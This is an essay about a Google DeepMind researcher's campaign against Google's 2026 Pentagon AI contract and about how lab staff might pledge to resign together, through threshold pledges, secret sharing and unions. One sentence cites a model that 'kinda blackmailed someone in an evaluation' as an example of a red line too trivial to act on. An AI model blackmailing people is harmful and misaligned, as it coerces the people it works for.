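In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Eight years earlier, some of Google's most senior AI researchers had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding to. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop the deal, mainly by persuading one of those researchers to use his influence. Turner left when Google signed the deal anyway.

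### A protest that worked

In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and at least a dozen resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described the departures in May as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Google was still defending its work on Maven at that point, but on 1 June Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to turn down other military contracts involving AI.

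A few days later, Google published principles for its use of AI. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how anyone would hold the company to these principles.

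The pledge followed in July. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised that they would "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using such weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research. The institute's *Press Release for LAWS Pledge* (2018) called this "concrete action". The pledge set a red line, but no signatory undertook to do anything in particular if their employer started supplying such weapons.

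### Google drops the ban

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new principles. The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* reported that the company's page no longer included the list of applications Google would not pursue, which had covered weapons. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and Manyika explained that billions of people now used AI and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought that democracies should win that competition and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security. Google would now assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

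In a later interview, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental thing had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Turner argued in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that this could not be true, since Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the weapons ban.

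Hassabis is partly right. The 2018 principles did include a test of whether benefits substantially outweighed risks, in almost the same words, and Google kept it. But Google removed the ban on weapons, which was a separate item on the list that no benefit could override.

An employee who had planned to resign if Google broke its AI principles would therefore have had no breach to cite by 2026, much like someone at Anthropic whose red line depended on the current RSP. The 2018 pledge was more durable in this respect because Google could not edit it.

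### The Pentagon's terms

In January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop those limits by the 27th, and Anthropic refused. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

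The word "lawful" may not rule out mass surveillance of Americans. Legal experts told Nolan that the US government can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance in practice.

OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google was still negotiating.

### One person instead of a hundred

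Turner's campaign began with a different issue. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that he was appalled in January when federal agents shot two people dead, and wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the parts of the Department of Homeland Security involved. The campaign widened when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies.

He considered the usual methods but rejected them because Google had already ignored a large petition about its immigration contracts, and he doubted that its executives would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. A current DeepMind employee later supported this doubt, telling the BBC that if staff who had joined for the original mission left, there was "a pipeline of people at the start of the careers" who could replace them, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With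 Military* (2026).

Turner expected Pichai to listen only to people who were hard to replace. He first imagined organising ten of them, then decided that one, Dean, might be enough. Dean was by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, its main AI project, and Turner expected his departure to leave the project in shambles. In the terms of the bargaining model, Dean's departure would be a large loss to the company but, because he was rich and famous, a relatively small loss to him.

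Turner also worried that Google could split a larger group. It might offer the senior members $15 million each to stay, and the group would fall apart if a few accepted. Members would not know how committed the others were, and each might decide that resigning alone would change nothing.

How serious this problem is depends on how many people have to leave. Suppose ten people have agreed to resign, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing the bonus. If the plan needs all ten, it has only an 11 percent chance of succeeding. If six departures are enough to hurt the company, the chance is 97 percent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but Turner worried that one person's acceptance would discourage the rest. A plan that relies on one person avoids that risk, but it fails if that person is unwilling.

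### The campaign

In late February, Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He contacted them privately about a petition to Dean, and about 250 staff signed it within a day or two. The signers asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. In the passages the New York Times published, they wrote that they loved working at Google, and they did not threaten to leave.

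The petition's limits on surveillance covered only Americans. According to the Times, the signatories had left out protection for non-Americans to improve their chances of success. Turner later regretted this and thought they should not have given up some of their demands before negotiations began.

Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris, he asked Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had also signed the 2018 pledge, to make a statement. Russell said from the stage that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee he chairs, would probably poll its members on taking a position. According to Turner, the poll never took place, and one reason he was given was that Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's demands.

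In March, AI professionals filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner encouraged colleagues to sign. Eighteen people from DeepMind did, eight of them through him. Dean, one of Google's most senior executives, also signed while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon.

Turner then took vacation days to write his 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask Pichai for. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes the proposal's two standards. The first barred Google's AI from being part of a system that attacked people without appropriate human control over each attack, and the second barred it from turning bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would check compliance with the first standard.

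The chief scientist would appoint a seven-person body to review contracts. The body could only advise, but if Google overruled it, all its AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. To make the idea easier to accept, Turner gave the cloud business two seats and limited any delay to ten days. He also added less important terms that he expected to bargain away.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not said what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to members of their teams, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. When he pressed the senior staff, they read his message but did not reply.

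Throughout, senior managers assured Turner that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo arguing that it would, but does not think he persuaded them.

In late April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter with a broader demand, that Google reject all classified work. They saw no other way to guarantee that nobody would use its AI for serious harm. Twenty directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed under their own names, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner also signed, because he thought a red line in the wrong place was better than none. He learned from a Signal group at 11:45 one night that Google had agreed to the deal.

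Google and the Pentagon agreed in the contract that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect this. Google has no right to veto lawful uses, and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, but did not explicitly mention the agreement. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know the agreement existed. An employee who had planned to quit over such a contract could easily not have known that Google had signed one.

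### How much of this can outsiders check?

Journalists reported the petition, the brief, the letter and the contract independently of Turner. His is the only public account of the lunch, the handling of his proposal and the managers' assurances. He chose not to quote private conversations without permission and acknowledged in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that readers could not verify his descriptions of them. He also wrote that several senior employees, whom he did not name, had signalled they would support Dean if Dean confronted Pichai.

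Turner believes that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks the contract would otherwise have contained at least some binding limits. But Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, in which case Google could only have signed or walked away. Dean might therefore have threatened to resign without changing the contract. Turner's inference is more plausible if the Pentagon was willing to negotiate, and OpenAI's contract suggests it was, at least a little.

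Turner suggests that so many senior people did so little partly because they feared the Trump administration, though this is a guess about their motives. Dean had reaffirmed his pledge on social media before the deal, but neither he nor Legg seems to have explained publicly how he understood the pledge afterwards.

### A more wary customer

The clearest sign that staff had some influence is that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in a passage Turner quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, that these officials were reluctant because Google had dropped Maven in 2018. Google employees' signatures on the brief added to their concerns, and some worried that the company might back out again.

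So a dozen resignations and a petition still affected how a customer saw Google eight years later. This did not stop the deal, and nobody has shown that it caused a delay. It might even have made the terms worse, since a customer who expects a supplier to back out has a reason to insist on a contract that gives the supplier no veto.

Google also had stronger reasons for signing in 2026 than it had for keeping Maven. Most of its competitors had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just shown what it would do to a company that refused. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position. She also said Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. The April letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number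 in 2018.

### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines before it signed its own deal, and it maintained that its contract protected those red lines. Workers at both OpenAI and Google had called for limits on military AI in February. None of OpenAI's staff seem to have announced beforehand that they would resign if the company signed.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation, Landymore reported. She complained that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the safeguards, but she also thought AI had an important role in national security. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* quotes her expressing "deep respect" for chief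 executive Sam Altman and the team. She objected mainly to how OpenAI had made the decision, so a slower process might have kept her even if it had led to a similar contract.

Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Other staff had also objected, and customers had boycotted ChatGPT, so Kalinowski's resignation was at most one of several causes.

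Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for some kinds of domestic surveillance. Google's contract had no such guarantee. But OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and other clauses may undermine the guarantee.

### Who left

When Turner published his essay, the only other person he knew to have left Google over the Pentagon deal was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Mayrhofer told colleagues that resigning had become "unavoidable", according to TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*. More departures followed in October.

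| Who resigned | Position | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a dozen people | Google staff | 2018 | Project Maven |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of hardware and robotics, OpenAI | After the February 2026 deal | OpenAI had not defined the limits first |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | After the April 2026 deal | No binding limits on weapons or surveillance |
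| René Mayrhofer | Director of Android platform security, Google | June 2026 | Classified work for the Pentagon |
| Andreas Kirsch | AI researcher, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Oversight too weak for military use or for superintelligence |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Work with the US and Israeli militaries |

None of the people named in the table seems to have published a quitting condition. Turner began to think about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign. He thinks he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had not signed, so the deal probably brought his departure forward.

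Liguori took much longer. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about its cloud contract with Israel. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, and resigned about six months later. By then her objection was broader, and she told colleagues she no longer believed Google's AI would be good for society overall. If she had set a quitting condition with a deadline, she might have left in May, or decided then that the deal was not enough reason to go.

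### What did the pledge require of its signers?

Turner thinks the honest options for those who stayed were to explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, to say they no longer held it, or to quit. In his view, continuing to improve an AI system counts as support for autonomous weapons if the company supplies that system, without enforceable limits, to a military that wants such weapons.

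A signer could reasonably read the promise more narrowly, as a commitment not to work on these weapons or help anyone build them. Someone who makes Gemini better at writing code has arguably kept that promise, even if a customer later misuses the model. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current language models are too slow and large to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent for future systems.

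Google also seems to have been willing to refuse some weapons work. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Turner welcomed this. In reply to the narrow reading, he argued that under an "all lawful use" contract, Google would no longer find out what the military was doing, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

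The pledge is too vague to show which reading is right, so it is unclear whether signers had to resign. Turner's request for an explanation is easier to defend. The signers had let a campaign use their names to persuade others, and they could easily have said whether they thought the contract was compatible with their promise. Google has answered only in general terms. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles.

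Because the signers had not said what they would do, Pichai had no public promise to tell him that any of them would leave if he signed. Colleagues could not tell whether anyone had broken their word, either. A more useful version might have been:

"If my employer agrees to supply AI to a military without an enforceable ban on its use in lethal autonomous weapons, then within 60 days of learning this I will either resign or publish my reasons for staying."

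A signer who heard about Google's deal when the news broke would have faced a deadline in late June. Dean was still at Google then. He left later in the summer with three colleagues to found a startup. He said they left because they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. Turner added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon.

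## Can staff commit to leave together?

A company can usually absorb the loss of one engineer, but its managers may change a decision to avoid losing fifty. Getting fifty people to leave at once is hard. Alex Turner gave up on organising even ten people at Google, partly because none of them would have known how committed the others were. This doubt can stop a group from acting even when nearly all its members are willing to leave together.

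### Why each person waits for the others

Suppose ten employees agree that their company has crossed a red line, and each would resign once enough of the others had. The number of resignations a person needs to see first is their threshold, a concept the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 to explain why some riots and strikes spread while others die out. In this group the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

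The person with a threshold of 0 resigns first, followed by the people with thresholds of 1 and 2. Everyone who remains needs at least four others to leave first, so the resignations stop at three. Managers might conclude that the other seven did not care much, even though one more resignation would have led all the rest to resign.

Now suppose the ten can sign a pledge to resign that becomes binding only once five people have signed. The five with the lowest thresholds can all sign, because each would have four others leaving with them. When they go, the person who needed five others to leave first follows, then the person who needed six, and so on until all ten have left. This happens without anyone becoming more worried about the company, because the pledge means nobody has to be the fourth to leave.

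The pledge works only if people sign honestly. It binds no one until the fifth person signs, so someone might sign to look principled while expecting it to fall short. Somebody also has to verify the signatories' identities, or one person could sign twice from different email addresses and trigger the pledge with only four people.

The signatories then have to actually resign. If one of the two people with a threshold of 4 backs out in time for the others to notice, the other has only three companions and stays too, leaving just the three who would have resigned anyway. Asking for more signatures would not make this group any safer, because each additional person also needs at least one more companion. A company can exploit this by paying a few people to stay. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google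 raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

People join much more readily when they risk little by doing so. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. None of the signatories had promised to leave. Axios counted more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, and Lovely reports that the totals eventually reached nearly 1,000 at Google and over 100 at OpenAI.

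### When nearly all of OpenAI threatened to leave

OpenAI employees took only a weekend to organise the largest collective threat to resign at a frontier lab. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the board demanding that all the directors resign and that Altman return, along with the company's president, Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join a new AI group that Altman and Brockman were going to lead at Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman.

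Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. The staff also had money at stake in Altman's return, because his dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the share sale later went ahead.

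In the bargaining model's terms, the signatories would have lost very little by leaving, while the company would have lost almost everyone. With so many names on the letter, even people with high thresholds could sign safely. The threat may still have been partly a bluff, since an employee later told Business Insider that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft. But the directors would have risked the whole company by testing the threat.

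The episode shows that a joint threat can work very quickly, but the staff were not enforcing a safety commitment. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board the power to dismiss the chief executive so that it could put the mission ahead of profit, and the staff overrode the board when it used that power. They had a popular leader, a rich employer ready to hire them and a financial reason to act. Safety staff who object to a profitable release would probably have to oppose their chief executive and see their own shares lose value. Another lab might well hire them, but that would be little help to someone who thinks that lab is just as dangerous.

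### Two proposals from 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge in which each signatory would agree to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal is modelled on a moratorium in biology, in which researchers voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

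Another proposal, from an essay on whether AI safety needs a union, is for employees to agree to resign together if their company crosses certain red lines. A third party would hold the names and tell the employer how many people had signed.

| | Pledge to stop work | Agreement to resign |
|---|---|---|
| What signatories give up | Some months of work, and perhaps their job | Their job |
| What sets it off | N signatures at every lab | The employer crosses a shared red line |
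| What the employer sees beforehand | Public totals for each lab, with the labs' names hidden | The number of its own staff who have signed |
| Who decides that the moment has come | Nobody, because it depends on a count | Possibly the third party |

If the pledge to stop work succeeds, it has the large advantage of stopping work at every lab. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals would carry on. Stopping work is also a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so people's thresholds for taking part should be lower.

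But reaching N at every lab is hard. The proposal's initial list has seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had a 70 percent chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance of all seven succeeding would be only 8 percent. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise this to 17 percent. Growing support at one lab might encourage people at another, which would improve the odds, but the result would still depend on the lab with the least interested staff.

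The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development gives some idea of who might sign a pledge to leave. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. He notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. If only the same people signed the pledge, it would fail for any useful value of N.

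Even those numbers are probably too high, since the letter didn't commit anyone to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". If the organisers set N at 50 to make it reachable, the stoppage might involve less than 1% of Anthropic's staff. That would slow research only if the 50 were unusually important or many others joined them.

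Choosing K involves a similar tradeoff. A commenter on the pledge estimated that the labs the commenter trusted less were two to five months behind the leaders. If those labs didn't join, a stoppage much longer than that could therefore let them take the lead, while a one-month stoppage might achieve little more than publicity.

The pledge's author thinks it could help even if it never took effect. A public total would show how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow the race, and if few signed, that would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. The total could also be misleading. If only 30 researchers signed, a company could say that hardly anyone was worried, even if hundreds had stayed away because they feared losing a visa or unvested shares, or thought the plan would fail.

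### Agreeing on the red line

The agreement to resign needs only one company's staff, but they have to agree on what would make them leave. The essay proposes that everyone sign the same text, because an employer can understand one agreement with 200 signatories more easily than 200 slightly different ones. But safety staff disagree about a lot. Suppose three red lines have 40 supporters each in an office, but only ten people support all three. An agreement to resign if the company crosses any of the three would attract ten signatories, while three separate agreements would attract 40 each.

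A shared red line, like an individual's, has to be serious enough to make the threat believable and early enough for leaving to matter. A model that "kinda blackmailed someone in an evaluation" is the essay's example of a line that is too trivial. Its author expects a company that cares little about safety to search the text of the commitment for loopholes.

Somebody must then declare a breach. The essay suggests giving this job to the third party but says that this may only shift the problem to someone else. An outsider may lack the evidence, while the signatories have a reason to decide that nothing serious has happened. As a compromise, any ten signatories could call a secret vote, and the agreement would take effect if 60 percent thought the company had crossed the line. The third party would count the votes and check that the alleged breach was covered by the agreement's text. A two-week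 deadline for the vote would make it harder for the company to wait for people to calm down.

### Checking the names and keeping them secret

Staff can sign more safely if their employer does not know, but the number of signatures means little unless someone has checked that the signatories work at the company. A message to a work email address would confirm this, but the employer may be able to read it. The pledge's author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work address without risk. A lawyer could instead inspect a payslip on a video call, which is slow but leaves nothing on the company's computers. People fear exposure even when they sign statements that require little sacrifice, since many withheld their names when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

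Whoever holds the list might leak it, lose it to a hacker or have to give it to a court. The essay suggests borrowing from Callisto, a nonprofit whose system helps survivors of sexual assault find out whether their attacker has attacked anyone else. A survivor enters the attacker's identity, and the system encrypts the record. The survivor's contact details stay locked until another survivor names the same person. The two records together then unlock both survivors' details for a counsellor, who can explain their options to them.

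The mathematics behind this is called secret sharing. For example, if the key to a list is the number 7, it can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x, which meets the vertical axis at 7. One person gets the point (1, 10) and another gets (2, 13). Lines through a single point can meet the axis at any height, so neither person can work out the key alone. With both points, anyone can draw the line and read off the 7. A pledge that needs five people would use a curve such as y = 7 + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴, which can be determined from any five of its points but no fewer. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which someone with too few points learns nothing about the key.

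In a pledge, each verified signatory could deposit an encrypted name and one point. The names would stay unreadable until the fifth point arrived. However, whoever creates the curve could read the names early, so it would be safer to divide that task among several organisations.

Secret sharing does not keep out impostors. If four people have signed a pledge that needs five signatures, a manager who signs under a false identity unlocks all four names. The risk is smaller when the pledge needs 200 signatures, but then honest signatories may wait years for enough others to sign. Secret sharing also provides no way to determine whether a company has broken a promise, so an agreement to resign would still need a person or a vote to declare a breach.

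Secrecy also weakens the threat, because an employer that knows only that 60 people would leave cannot tell whether they are its best researchers or people it could easily replace. The third party could add that the 60 include half of the people who run safety tests, but on a small team that might be enough to identify them.

Under the pledge to stop work, the website would publish the signatories' names once enough people had signed. This is good, because everyone who had stopped could see who had signed but carried on working. Signatories' reputations would be at stake just when they were most tempted to break the promise.

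### Changing one's mind

People's circumstances change, so a pledge that may last for years needs a way out. Under the proposed pledge to stop work, people could revoke their pledge and would be expected to do so if they left the lab where they signed. Otherwise the count would gradually include more former employees.

If people can withdraw instantly, though, the total may collapse as it nears the threshold. Suppose a pledge needs 100 signatures and has 99. Someone who signed without intending to quit now has a strong reason to withdraw, and others who see the total fall may follow. A 30-day delay before a withdrawal takes effect would stop this last-minute rush while still letting people withdraw because their child has fallen ill or they have come to disagree with the pledge. The delay should not apply to people who have left the company, since they have no job there to quit.

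Neither proposal seems to have produced a working pledge by early December 2026. The person who proposed the pledge to stop work was asking for feedback and could not lead the project at the time. The first planned step was to ask lab employees in a survey which version, if any, they would sign. The survey would probably need an ethics review by a university or similar partner, because even answering might put someone's job at risk. No results have appeared, so employees' real thresholds remain unknown.

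### What American labour law allows

A union would give staff a permanent organisation for acting together, so they would not have to build one during a crisis. *Unions for AI safety?* argues that a union could also protect people who report safety violations, and that workers organised across companies and countries could slow down several labs at once.

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires a private employer to bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". It does not generally require bargaining over what to build, whom to sell to or who sits on the board. A union may raise these subjects, but it cannot lawfully insist on them to the point of deadlock. OpenAI could therefore refuse to discuss whether to release a model. A union would have a better case for bargaining over a rule against punishing staff who decline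 to work on that model, because such a rule looks more like a term of employment.

The Act does not protect supervisors, who are employees with the authority to do things such as hire, fire, discipline or direct others, using independent judgement. Leading a team therefore does not automatically make a researcher a supervisor. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who help to set company policy. Some of the senior staff who write safety frameworks might fall into that group.

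Under the Supreme Court's 1938 Mackay Radio decision, US employers can permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands. Those workers go on a list for future vacancies but may not get their old jobs back. Workers who strike over an employer's unfair labour practices have a stronger right to return. Workers who stay on full pay but refuse part of the job generally have no protection, which could be a problem for American researchers who wanted to do only safety work for K months.

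The essay on unions was pessimistic for several of these reasons. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, largely disagreed in a thread on X, and the essay's author then came to think a union was possible. A reader pointed out that unions have already negotiated terms that address some of the difficulties. A contract can require just cause for dismissal, guarantee notice and severance pay, and let shares keep vesting during a strike. These terms wouldn't give safety staff a vote on releases, but they would make refusing less risky and so lower people's thresholds.

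A union also represents people who do not share safety staff's concerns. If most of a lab's employees want faster progress or a higher share price, as OpenAI's may have in 2023, their union could press for that.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt is at Google DeepMind in London. In early May 2026, days after Google's deal with the Pentagon became public, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition. Only union members voted (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), so the result does not show what most staff thought. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked to represent about 1,000 people.

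They wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. That right would let employees act on some of their red lines without leaving or waiting for others.

On 19 May, Google rejected the request but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The two sides had 20 working days for the talks and could agree to extend them. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to force recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

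The parties also disagree about what a recognised union could discuss. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson said the request Google had turned down was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". British law guarantees bargaining over only these subjects to a union that wins recognition through the Committee, though an employer can agree to more. Employees told Steinhorn, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), that the company was now arguing they could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they worked on. If Google keeps to that position, the union could win its ballot and still have no right to bargain over the military work that led people to join.

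The ballot had not yet been held by 1 December. It would cover about 1,200 people, and the organisers hoped more than half would vote. Meanwhile, a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

Some staff had also threatened "research strikes". In the Guardian's description, which Lovely quotes, researchers would hold back work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini, but continue with minor updates so that nobody noticed. They would keep the pay they would lose by resigning, while withholding the work Google values most.

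But managers who do not know about a secret strike have no reason to make concessions, and they may blame slow progress on bad luck. The researchers could announce the strike without naming those taking part, but it would still be hard to prove that anyone had held anything back. British law also protects strikers only if their union has held a ballot and given the employer notice, so secret strikers would not be protected. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel.

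No research strike seems to have taken place, though outsiders might not notice one. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that the staff were not close to a strike but had a lot of leverage because systems like Gemini need constant maintenance. As of early December, Google had neither recognised the unions nor restored the weapons ban.

A current DeepMind employee also told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were becoming interested in organising, especially over corporate governance that could concentrate power. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign military contracts, but does not expect them to stop the companies from trying to automate AI research. A company can give up one contract and keep its main business, but automating research is close to the centre of the labs' aims, so staff would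 need to threaten a much larger loss to prevent it.

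## What does leaving cost?

In the bargaining model, an employee resigns after a breach only if staying would be worse for her than leaving. By leaving a frontier lab, she can lose shares worth more than her salary, the right to live in the country, daily contact with her closest friends and access to the models she studies. She can reduce some of these losses well before any breach, which makes a promise to resign easier to keep and easier for managers to believe.

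### Which shares does a leaver lose?

Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in instalments, often over four years. Someone who resigns loses the unvested shares and normally keeps the rest, although OpenAI's exit agreements once put vested equity at risk too. Many companies also have a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. OpenAI dropped its six-month cliff for new staff in December 2025, so a recruit who leaves within the first six months now gives up less.

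Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash unless the company arranges a sale. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was preparing one. Anthropic later let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation.

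A stock market listing eventually lets people sell their shares whenever they like. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages nearly $44 million each, but early staff probably hold far more and recent recruits far less. OpenAI does not seem to have listed by early December, although Axios in June expected it to publish its listing documents before Anthropic set a price (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

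After a company goes public, a lock-up agreement usually prevents existing shareholders from selling for a set period. For most of Anthropic's shareholders, that period is up to 180 days. However, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found in the prospectus that directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees, but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Even so, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, as Pollard explained in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

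A lock-up delays the sale of shares that someone already owns. They keep those shares if they resign, so a lock-up is a much weaker reason to stay than unvested equity. But someone who resigned from Anthropic this month could own several million dollars of shares and still need savings to pay the rent.

### Leaving six months early

A hypothetical employee has 6,000 shares vesting once a year, and the next vesting date is six months away. If she resigned today, she would give up about $526,000 before tax, based on Anthropic's closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. If she also moved from a salary of $300,000 to one of $150,000, she would lose another $75,000 over the six months.

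The amount she would lose by leaving depends heavily on the vesting schedule. If 1,500 shares vested every three months, she would already own half of the year's 6,000, and leaving would cost her the other 3,000, worth about $263,000.

She could wait for the next vesting date, but if the company keeps granting her shares, there will always be another. A quitting condition can limit how long she waits. For example, it might let her stay for a vesting date less than 30 days away, but no longer.

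She also cannot know what the shares will be worth. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, which would have made her 6,000 worth $669,000, but they lost more than a fifth of that value within three trading sessions. Pau noted in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply in the six months after its listing, and that staff who had kept theirs lost out.

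### When the money is for charity

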